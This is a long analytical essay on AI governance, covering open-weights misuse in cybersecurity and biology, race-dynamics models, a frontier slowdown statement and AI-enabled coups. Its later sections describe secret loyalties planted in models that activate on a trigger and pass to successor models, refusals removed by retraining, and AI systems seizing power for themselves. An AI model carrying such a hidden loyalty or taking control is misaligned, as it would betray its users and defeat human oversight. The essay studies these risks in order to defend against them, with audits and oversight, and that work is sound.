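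Willison calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face more cautiously says that it is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

The alternative to wide access is special access for trusted defenders, which already existed in part. By May, Anthropic had started a program that lifts some safeguards for verified security professionals, yet Hugging Face still encountered refusals in July. Many organizations won't think of joining such a program until they need it.

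The attacking models were closed too, and one was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Keeping it private didn't protect Hugging Face, but publishing it might have been worse, since anyone could then have used the same skills against far less prepared targets. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, treats the incident as a preview of what typical attackers will be able to do in the coming months.

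### Biology

Amodei rejects the open-weights letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In Anthropic's July statement, he worries that biology will strongly favor attackers, because capable models might let people quickly make pandemic-level weapons from widely available materials, while defenses would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to produce Covid vaccines quickly. He offers this as a concern and wants the tests he proposes to settle the question.

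Barak is less sure whether wide access favors attackers or defenders with biological weapons than he is in cybersecurity. A biological attacker has to obtain materials, produce the weapon and spread it without being detected, and such attacks are very rare, while cyberattacks happen all the time. But he thinks lack of knowledge may be a larger obstacle for biological weapons than for chemical or nuclear ones, because many people could get the materials and equipment. He sees model refusals as a way to gain time to develop better defenses, since he doesn't expect anyone to keep the information out of open models forever.

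The disagreement is partly about which defenses to count. Amodei's comparison is strongest for vaccines, which usually have to match the pathogen. Masks and air filters don't, so they can be ready on the day of an attack, but only if governments start buying and distributing them long before.

Biological defense also depends less than cybersecurity on the public having dangerous knowledge. Every organization with a website has to defend it and may need AI that understands attacks, whereas a nurse can wear a respirator without knowing any virology. The people who do need expert help with dangerous pathogens mostly work in laboratories and companies that a supplier could verify. Restricting this knowledge would inconvenience some legitimate researchers, but it would hinder defenders much less than a similar restriction in cybersecurity.

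*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a controlled trial of how much AI helps beginners. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Together, the tasks modeled part of the work of producing a virus. Among the AI users, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. The AI users had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

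AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Together the two trials suggest that beginners using these models could get good answers but still struggled to apply them in hands-on work.

That is mildly reassuring about models from 2025 but is weak evidence about today's. The laboratory trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit, because only about nine people across both groups completed the core tasks. It also tested typical novices over a few weeks, whereas a determined group could practice for longer or recruit someone with training.

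### Whether safeguards survive release

People who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals with a little further training. A more lasting safeguard is to make sure the model never learns dangerous material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), then tried to teach the models what they had missed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times better than safeguards added after training. Filtering didn't noticeably harm the models' unrelated abilities.

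The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so connecting one to a search tool could restore some of what the filter had removed. The models were also very small by frontier standards, and a much more capable one might work out the missing facts. Filtering therefore makes misuse harder for some time after release, but nobody has shown that it makes a frontier model permanently safe. Mandatory tests of open models would have to include serious attempts to retrain them and give them tools, because attackers can do both.

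Filtering training data is less promising for cybersecurity, because a model that had never learned how attackers corrupt a computer's memory would be bad at finding and fixing the flaws that let them do it.

### Adaptation buffers

If safeguards on released models eventually fail and other developers match today's closed models, society has limited time to prepare. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an adaptation buffer. It starts when a dangerous capability first appears in frontier models and ends when the capability spreads widely. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

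Responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, Toner accepts its premise that terrorists with advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but she thinks trying to deny them a fixed level of ability indefinitely would be ineffective and increasingly authoritarian. A government can monitor the few places that can train the very best model, because the cost of doing so keeps rising. But any particular ability quickly gets cheaper to reproduce, and within a couple of years a good laptop can often do what once took a world-class computing cluster. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

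Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already proposed reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread, alongside efforts to control its spread. Toner's version adds a deadline. If people can foresee a capability at time $t_0$, it becomes widely available at time $t_1$, and a defense takes time $d$ to put in place, then the defense will be ready only if

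$$d \le t_1 - t_0$$

Defenders can make $d$ smaller by preparing, for example by setting up vaccine factories before an outbreak. They can make $t_1$ later by delaying open releases for months or a year or two, which Toner supports. They can also make $t_0$ earlier with better forecasts, including trials of how much AI helps novices. When Toner wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had said its models were on the cusp of giving meaningful help.

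For cybersecurity, she suggests using the time to train the operators of power grids and other critical systems, build the newest models into defensive software and plan for recovery after major attacks. For biology, her examples include DNA-synthesis screening, disease monitoring, broad-spectrum antivirals and stockpiles of protective equipment. She says experts should draw up the actual lists of measures.

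One objection is that defenders don't need a buffer because they will always have better AI than terrorists. Toner agrees that better AI could help in some cases, but says somebody has to put it to work. Project Glasswing supports her point, since defenders there had an excellent model and still couldn't patch the findings fast enough.

A buffer can also end without warning, for example if somebody discovers a technique that makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking. Toner is pessimistic about the world's chances if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive within a few years. Her argument also excludes the risk of AI systems taking over, which people have no experience adapting to.

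### What this implies for each field

In software, wide access to models that find and fix flaws seems to do more good than harm. Calif and Wiz used such models to find the PHP flaws, and Hugging Face needed a model that would look at an attack. The case for delaying wide access is strongest for models that are much better than earlier ones at exploiting flaws. The length of the delay should depend on how many serious flaws people have repaired, because a long list of unrepaired flaws helps whoever gets hold of it. Governments and AI companies could do more by paying maintainers and automating updates than by finding another ten thousand bugs. Defenders also need models they can count on in an emergency, either through access arranged in advance or on their own machines.

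Nuclear weapons are hard to build in large part because the material is scarce, so governments gain more from guarding uranium and plutonium than from restricting general-purpose models.

The case for restricting access is stronger in biology. Defenders lose less from restriction, the physical defenses take longer to put in place, and a developer can't withdraw a published model that turns out to be dangerous. The laboratory trial is a reason not to assume that every model with some biological knowledge is a weapon, but it doesn't justify publishing one that can guide a beginner through the practical work. Developers could publish models without that ability, after testing whether retraining or a search tool brings it back, and limit the more capable ones to verified researchers. Other developers will probably build equally capable models, so restriction helps much more if governments use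 the delay to buy the masks.

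## Whether fewer developers would mean less racing

Masks and software patches protect people from what others do with AI, but they do much less to protect against a developer losing control of its own system because it rushed. Supporters of centralization say that a developer with fewer rivals would be freer to take more care. That is true in a simple model of the race, but a real merger might also change how other countries behave, which could cancel the benefit.

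### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument as a game in which $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

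The number $\mu$ measures how much skill matters. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety. If $\mu$ is 5, the most skilled team will usually win anyway, but if $\mu$ is 1, a reckless team can beat a much more skilled one.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the level of enmity between teams. At $e=0$ the teams don't care who wins, and at $e=1$ each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

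Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all the teams are equally careful and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more to the team than losing to a rival, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it already had a $1/n$ chance of winning, and any AI it builds is now more dangerous, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

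$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety.

A team with no rivals would choose complete safety. When $\mu=1$ and $e=1$, two teams each choose a safety level of $s=1/2$, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose $s=1/5$, which raises the risk to 80%. A team in a larger field has less reason to be careful, because it probably won't be the one whose AI gets built.

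The formula depends on enmity and the number of teams only through their product, $en$, so making rivals less hostile can reduce the risk as much as having fewer of them. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are exactly as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1. Halving the enmity in the example would eliminate the risk with two teams and reduce it from 80% to 60% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

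| What each team knows | $\mu=1$, $e=1$, two teams | $\mu=1$, $e=1$, five teams | $\mu=5$, $e=0.5$, two teams | $\mu=5$, $e=0.5$, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

In every column, the safest condition is the one in which teams don't know how they compare with their rivals. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry.

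Adding teams makes the race safer in one case, where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks there, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With two teams, each takes risks if its capability is below 1.5 out of 5, and the chance that both are that weak is 9%. With five teams, each takes risks below 3, but the chance that all five are below 3 is only about 8%. When they are, the best of them also tends to be near 3, where the cuts to safety are small. In the top row, when $\mu=5$ and $e=0.5$, the risk stays at zero until there are more than ten teams.

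These exceptions probably don't describe today's industry well. Developers publish their test scores and sell their models to anyone, including one another, so they know a lot about their rivals' capabilities, though less about unreleased models. That puts them closest to the bottom row, where extra teams always add danger. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They think splitting a team would help only in very specific situations, because the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other.

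### What the model omits

In the model, safety only slows a team down. Real companies can also gain from it, because customers may prefer a safer product and a good reputation may keep regulators away. Competitors also have a motive to find flaws in one another's systems. Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" and says it has been his company's strategy from the beginning. But Amodei (2026) concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was no longer enough and that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. Few people had more reason to believe in the race to the top, so his change of mind is fairly strong evidence that it doesn't fully offset the race to the bottom.

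The model also has no regulator. Suppose one required every team to choose a safety level of at least 0.9. In the example with $\mu=1$ and $e=1$, where nobody knows any team's capability, all the teams would choose exactly 0.9. The risk would be 10% whether there were two teams or fifty. Merging five teams into two without any rule would leave the risk at 50%. A good rule could therefore reduce the risk more than a merger, but the regulator would have to measure safety well enough to enforce it, and nobody can yet measure $s$ for a real AI system.

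Another omission makes a single project look safer: the model leaves out the possibility that a team tries hard to make its AI safe and fails. A lone team in the model is perfectly safe because it has no reason to skimp on safety and complete safety is always achievable. An outcome also counts as a success in the model if the winner keeps perfect control of its AI and uses it to rule everyone else.

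Finally, the model doesn't assign teams to countries or account for how a merger might change attitudes. Suppose there are four American companies and one Chinese company, with an enmity of 0.4. If the American companies merge and each government comes to see the other side's project as a weapons program, enmity might rise to 1. The product $en$ would stay at 2, so the risk in the example would still be 50%. Whether a Western merger reduces racing may depend mostly on how it affects relations with China.

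### What a merger would do to the American lead

When every team in the model knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is. Forethought reasons similarly about countries. The further the United States is ahead of China, the less pressure it is under to race and the longer it can pause. A pause would be most valuable after AI matches people but before it far surpasses them, when safety research could use the strongest systems and people could still correct mistakes. Faster American progress now could therefore mean less racing later.

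A merged project could pool the computing power of all the Western laboratories, which would speed it up. But it would probably be more bureaucratic, and with fewer independent teams it might have fewer new ideas. China might also try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made.

China could speed up as well. If it responded by merging its own projects more efficiently than the United States did, the American lead would shrink. Forethought thinks China would probably respond this way, and that racing between the two countries would therefore probably intensify. This prediction could be wrong if China lacks the chips to compete or if the American merger goes unusually smoothly.

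Theft complicates this further, because a lead disappears if the rival steals the model. If the United States is 12 months ahead and there is a 50% chance that China will steal its best model's weights, its expected lead is 6 months. If a merger extends the lead to 18 months but provokes a bigger espionage effort with a 70% chance of success, the expected lead falls to 5.4 months. Forethought expects a merged project to protect its models better against weaker thieves than against China, which is among the most capable thieves and would have the strongest motive.

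Even a long lead helps only if the leader is willing to slow down and lose some of it. A government that merged its laboratories to beat China would find it politically hard to stop halfway and let China catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent already said in September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese won't, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Officials who think that way will protect a 12-month lead, and the extra safety that was supposed to justify the merger may never arrive.

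### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and argue that a national race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They reason from two assumptions made by people who favor racing: that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

The advantage would have to arrive too suddenly for rivals to keep pace, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. But then a nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to sabotage the project before it was finished, as Hendrycks and colleagues also predict, and might hope that a limited attack wouldn't lead to all-out war. A centralized project would be easier to attack because everything would be in fewer places.

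Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each of the three ways the United States could avoid this danger. China might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The project might stay secret, but its buildings and electricity use would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that would mean a very close race in which neither side had time for safety.

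Winning the race would bring further dangers. AI that improved fast enough to overwhelm every rival army would give its developers very little time to adapt their methods of controlling it. If they did keep control, they would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country, and liberal democracy might not survive there even if the race was meant to save it.

Katzke and Futerman then ask whether the two countries could agree not to race. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They think the real situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back so long as the other does too. In their illustration, a country gets the following payoffs:

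| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

If $p$ is the probability that the other country holds back, then holding back is worth $10p$ and racing is worth $2p+(1-p)$. Holding back is better whenever $p$ is above 1/9, or about 11%. Inspections would therefore not have to be close to perfect, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that an agreement would need much enforcement.

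This conclusion depends heavily on valuing a win at only 2. If a country valued winning the race at 9, it would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it valued winning at more than 10, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust would be enough. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments want security rather than domination. Yet they quote a 2024 essay in which Amodei hoped that democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". An American official who shared that hope might prefer winning to mutual restraint, and a Chinese official who read the essay would have reason to worry.

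Beliefs about the danger matter as much as values. In another of their examples, American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, while holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it. If they regard the two outcomes as equally bad, they will build it. An agreement that cut China's chance to 5% would change their minds, and so would evidence that the risk of losing control was 30%. Safety research that produces such evidence can therefore help diplomacy even when it doesn't solve any safety problems.

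The weakest part of the case is verification. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI because it would need the very largest data centers. They admit that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. It would also change if developers could reach superintelligence by using AI to automate AI research, since a company could do that research in the same data centers it uses to serve customers. Satellite images of the buildings wouldn't show which kind of work the computers were doing.

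### "Pacing the Frontier"

If a slowdown covered every developer, nobody would have to choose between a few developers who rush less and many who rush more. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies took a step in this direction by publishing a statement, "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

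The reasons they gave fit the race model closely. The companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody understands or controls the results. Society may need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face earlier that month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a company can stop alone for a while, at least after a serious accident.

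SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that the statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day, and Willison counted 1,324 by August 2. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 267 anonymous signatories in a copy of the first day's list. Named signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

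The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a tally from that evening:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are small, but the tally came only hours after publication, and senior researchers seem to have signed at a higher rate. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed the AI developer xAI, was notably absent.

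Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

The request was mild enough for people who disagree about the risks to sign it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said they wanted the ability to pause, with third-party support, rather than a pause itself. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording was much too soft for a technology that might wipe out humanity. He also doubted that the security measures and oversight it mentions could restrain rapidly self-improving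 AI. If he is right, a short slowdown would only postpone the disaster unless researchers used the time to find better safeguards.

### The antitrust suit

One of the OpenAI signatories, Geoff Penington, warned that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust problems. Less than two months later, in a September 4 letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together on pacing. Amodei published his essay on September 12, and within nine hours Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had publicly agreed with him, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

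The subscribers sued on September 18 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They argue that most of the companies' coordination happened on September 12, but that it began with "Pacing the Frontier". They cite the statement's remark about competitive pressure as evidence against the companies that employ its signatories.

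The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. It isn't obvious that the companies did agree, since four executives publicly endorsed slowing down without settling by how much or who would check. Settling those details privately would have made the slowdown more effective, but it would also have made the companies' legal problem worse.

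David Sacks, the former White House official who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Like the plaintiffs, he would accept a company slowing down on its own, but the race model predicts that companies won't do this for long. Altman replied to Amodei that the companies could start work on safety before they had an exemption or a law. That may be true of sharing test methods, but agreeing to delay products without that protection would be much riskier.

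The plaintiffs also have a good point that a pact among the leading companies would let them set the pace of a technology everyone depends on, without giving anyone outside a vote. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in first place loses less from a slowdown than one trying to overtake it, especially if the slowdown preserves everyone's position. Amodei may be sincere, but the public would be better protected if someone with no stake in the outcome set the pace.

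Getting the government to do so looks difficult. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, set out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

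### Who would enforce a slowdown

In a voluntary slowdown, if four of five companies stop improving their models, the fifth can easily take the lead, and the others know this. Enforcing a slowdown therefore requires an authority with powers the companies lack. It has to know what each company is working on, including research that never reaches customers, decide how fast is too fast, and be able to stop a company that disagrees, if necessary by cutting off its chips.

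The authority wouldn't need a frontier model of its own, which makes it less dangerous than a single national project. But it could come close to creating such a project by exempting one company from a slowdown. If a government let one company continue for reasons of national security, the public would see a slowdown while that company pulled further ahead of the others each month. Slowing only public releases would have a similar effect, because the companies and their government customers would keep improving AI that nobody else could use.

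The US government has already used some of this discretion. Nolan reports that in the two months before "Pacing the Frontier", the government restricted frontier models with few rules and little transparency. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. Officials may have had good reasons in each case, but outsiders had little way to tell whether they were treating the companies equally. Equal treatment would matter much more under a formal slowdown.

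One safeguard is to apply the same rules to everyone, including military projects. Buterin's proposal to switch off all industrial AI chips or none would do this automatically, but it would stop the safety research that the slowdown was meant to allow. A less drastic rule could limit how much computing power any developer uses to improve its models and exempt safety work. Somebody would then have to decide what counts as safety work, which is hard because the same research often makes a model both safer and more capable.

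Amodei accepts that without an international agreement to slow down, American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. If the United States and China enforced such an agreement by inspecting each other, neither would need to obey a world authority, and each would have a strong motive to catch the other cheating. But neither country's inspectors would have any particular reason to care whether the other government was abusing its control over its own companies. A treaty could therefore reduce the danger that one state will dominate the other and still leave each government more powerful at home.

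An authority also needs more force when it has more developers to watch. Inspectors could work permanently inside five companies, but not inside five thousand. Anyone responsible for a slowdown would therefore always have a reason to keep new developers out and to stop companies from publishing models that others could improve. So even a slowdown involves the choice between centralization and distribution, because it leaves several developers in place but centralizes the power to make rules for them, and it works best when there are few.

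That exchange could still be worthwhile, because a year's delay would give researchers time to make AI more controllable and everyone else time to fix software and stockpile masks. The delay could therefore reduce the risks of both loss of control and misuse. Its effect on power concentration would depend on whether courts, legislators and the public could still overrule the authority after the year ended.

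## Whether concentrated AI power can be held in check

A court can overrule a government only if officials, police and soldiers are willing to side with the court. A leader who tries to stay in office illegally therefore needs many people to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove much of this need. A small group, or even one person, might then be able to seize power in an established democracy.

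### How AI could help a small group seize power

If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and civil servants, a leader could replace people who might refuse orders with systems that obey only the leader. Each replacement might look sensible at the time. A defense ministry could automate its supply chain to save money, then its drones because they react faster than pilots, then much of its planning. This could become dangerous even if nobody intended a coup, because a later leader could inherit an army with few soldiers left to refuse an order. Barak, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, worries about a civilian version, a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter". These AI tax officials wouldn't leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to go after its opponents.

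A secret loyalty in an AI model is much harder to notice, and so to object to, than a ministry replacing its staff. Someone with enough control over training could produce a model that serves its official users well but works for that person in certain circumstances. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so the loyalty could pass from one model to the next. Suppose the head of an AI company plants one, and over several years the armed forces buy systems based on the company's models. The systems pass every test because they behave well until they receive a signal. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene, so the loyalty wouldn't have to reach every system.

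If a group plotting to seize power had exclusive access to the strongest AI, it could set a huge number of copies to work on hacking, weapons, propaganda and strategy. It could get expertise from the AI instead of recruiting human experts, any of whom might report the plot. If its systems were also well ahead of everyone else's, the people trying to stop it would have no comparable AI to help them.

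If merging projects caused the losses Forethought expects, each of these problems would get worse. A ministry that wanted to automate its work would have only one supplier, fewer outsiders could recognize a secret loyalty, and the project could keep its best systems to itself without losing customers to a competitor.

Someone plotting a coup with AI faces the risk that the AI might have goals of its own. If the plotter gives AI systems control of the army and removes everyone able to stop those systems, they can easily keep the power for themselves. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but not one who wrongly believed the systems were loyal, and the attempted coup could end in loss of control over the AI. Better alignment methods make AI less likely to seize power for itself, but they also make it more reliable for someone attempting a coup.

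Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so estimates of how likely one is are mostly guesswork. But Barak identifies some weaknesses that already exist. Laws meant to restrain governments don't anticipate what AI can do, such as mass surveillance or identifying anonymous people. In the United States, Congress and the courts have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI, and may be unable to check one that uses AI to act quickly. He worries less about AI making a few people very rich, because he expects voters to force a response as long as democracy survives.

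### When more projects make a seizure less likely

It seems obvious that power is safer in several hands than in one, but this depends on what the others can do about an attempt. Suppose that the leadership of each AI project would try to seize power with a probability of 10%, independently of the others:

| What a successful seizure takes | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The only project decides to try | $0.1$ | 10% |
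| All three projects must join in | $0.1^3$ | 0.1% |
| At least two of three must join in | $3(0.1^2)(0.9)+0.1^3$ | 2.8% |
| Any one of three can succeed alone | $1-0.9^3$ | 27% |

Going from one AI project to three could make a seizure of power a hundred times less likely if the projects check one another, or nearly three times more likely if they don't.

A real attempt would probably fall somewhere in between, with the other projects stopping some attempts and failing to stop others. If a lone project's attempt always succeeds, while an attempt by one of three succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one successful seizure among the three is

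$$1-(1-0.1r)^3$$

This is below 10% only when $r$ is less than about 35%, so the other two projects would have to defeat roughly two attempts in three for three projects to be safer than one. To do that, they would need AI nearly as good as the plotter's, a way to notice the plot in time, and a willingness to act. A competitor a year behind may have none of these.

Assuming independence also makes the risk look too low. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a president puts all three companies under pressure they can't resist. The chance that all three join in is then about 5%, or fifty times the figure in the table. Having three companies under one government therefore protects much less against abuse by that government than against abuse by one of the companies.

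The 10% might also change with the number of projects. The head of a project with no competitors might be more tempted to make an attempt, because it would be more likely to succeed. But the head of one of three projects might make an attempt out of fear that somebody else would do it first.

A dispute in early 2026 showed how competition can make one company's refusal less effective. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic objected to contract language that would have let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which restricted military agencies and defense contractors from using its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*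 (Axios, 2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say its agreement could still allow surveillance of American citizens.

An elected government was buying software, and there is a good argument that it should decide how its army uses AI, so the episode isn't evidence that anyone was planning a coup. It shows that a customer who needs only one willing supplier can get around a refusal more easily when there are several suppliers. On the other hand, the public learned about the disagreement because Anthropic was a separate company. It could refuse openly and challenge the label, and in June the two sides were still headed for federal court. Managers inside a national project could also have objected, but the government could have replaced them.

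### Audits and shared access

Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to adopt rules against using AI for a coup. They would back these rules with audits for secret loyalties, more openness about what AI systems can do, and access to those systems for several independent groups. A central project needs these checks more than competing companies do, because it has no competitors to expose it.

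Testing a finished model is a weak way to look for a secret loyalty. Suppose the loyalty appears only when the model reads a particular string of 20 lowercase letters. There are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ such strings, so an auditor who tried a billion every second for a year would cover about one in 600 billion of them. Auditors would do better to examine the training data, find out who changed it, and confirm that the model in use is the one they inspected. They would also have to do this for the earlier models that helped train it, because any of those could have passed on a loyalty.

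Auditors would need to check for misuse as well as loyalties, because the head of a project might use an honest, obedient model to plan a coup. They would need records of how insiders use the strongest systems, including versions without the usual safeguards, and executives would have to be unable to switch off the record-keeping. Forethought suggests outside oversight of how the leading project trains and uses its AI. It thinks this and similar measures could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely if governments implemented them well, though the leading project would still be hugely powerful.

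It also matters who receives the audit. If the auditors report only to the president, and the president planted the loyalty, their findings won't reach anyone who could intervene.

Giving legislatures, courts and journalists strong AI would help them keep up with the government. If a ministry sent a legislature's investigators 10 million documents, fifty people each reading 200 a day would need about four years to read them all, by which time the evidence might no longer matter. AI systems could read them in days, so officials could no longer hide wrongdoing by handing over more documents than investigators can read. Barak thinks ordinary citizens should have strong AI too, so that they can hold the government to account and make themselves heard.

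Investigators with an excellent model won't learn much without documents, so they also need a legal right to see what the government and the developer are doing. If the project under investigation also supplies their AI, a secret loyalty could make that AI overlook crucial evidence. If there were several developers, the investigators could use another developer's model, but with a single project they would have to trust an audit or use an older or weaker system.

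Sharing advanced AI so the public can supervise the government conflicts only partly with preventing misuse, such as terrorists learning to make weapons. A newspaper checking government contracts needs a model that can read, reason and search, but it doesn't need help with pathogens. A developer could give many journalists a strong model with strict biological safeguards, and a few vetted investigators a less restricted one. Some danger would remain, because people can get around safeguards.

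### Limits on what a project may do

A law could forbid a central project from making money, buying advertisements, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. The proposal to separate pre-training from sales includes some limits like these. Such limits would block several ordinary routes to political influence, and some violations would be easy to spot, since a project that bought a television network would struggle to hide the purchase for long.

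Forethought still considers such limits weaker than competition, because a government can reverse them. Enforcers may also need the project's help. For example, a government that relied on the project for defense might ignore a violation rather than switch off its own systems.

The timing of limits on an AI project matters a lot. A legislature can cut off the funding or electricity of a project that is only somewhat ahead of everyone else, but the same law is largely unenforceable once the project can outmaneuver the legislature and defend itself. Any rule meant to prevent a takeover therefore has to make violations visible early, for example by requiring outside approval before the project builds a much stronger model or replaces another layer of human staff.

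### Barak's case for oversight over character

Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. This would restore some of the protection society loses when AI replaces soldiers and officials, who can also refuse. Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, has a section on avoiding problematic concentrations of power. Barak calls it thoughtful and shares the intention, but he thinks relying on a model's character to prevent such a concentration is doomed to fail.

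One of his reasons is that he thinks it is undemocratic for companies to design AI systems that could decide for themselves to leak classified information. He would not want an AI system to do this, even though he believes Edward Snowden's leaks were good for Americans' civil liberties.

A model also usually has too little information. A human official can go home, talk to the neighbors and read the news, but a model in a secure government facility receives only what its users show it, so it may be unable to tell a power grab from a lawful operation. The military will also want systems that follow clear rules in wartime, and Barak expects this to create strong pressure for models that refuse less. He would like AI to have good character, as a helpful neighbor does, but he would not rely on it to act heroically.

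This argument is persuasive about systems that would use their own judgment to stop a coup, but less so about systems that would decline to take part in one. Refusing an order to fire on a crowd doesn't reveal secrets, and "do not use force against the legislature" is about as clear and predictable as a rule can be. Many armies already expect their soldiers to refuse plainly illegal orders.

Refusals have other limits, though. A plotter could divide the work into thousands of tasks that each look harmless, such as mapping a building or drafting a staff rota. Whoever controls a model's training can also usually train its refusals away. Refusals would therefore help against a general who bought a system from someone else, but would do very little against the person in charge of building it, unless that person needed others' permission to change the model.

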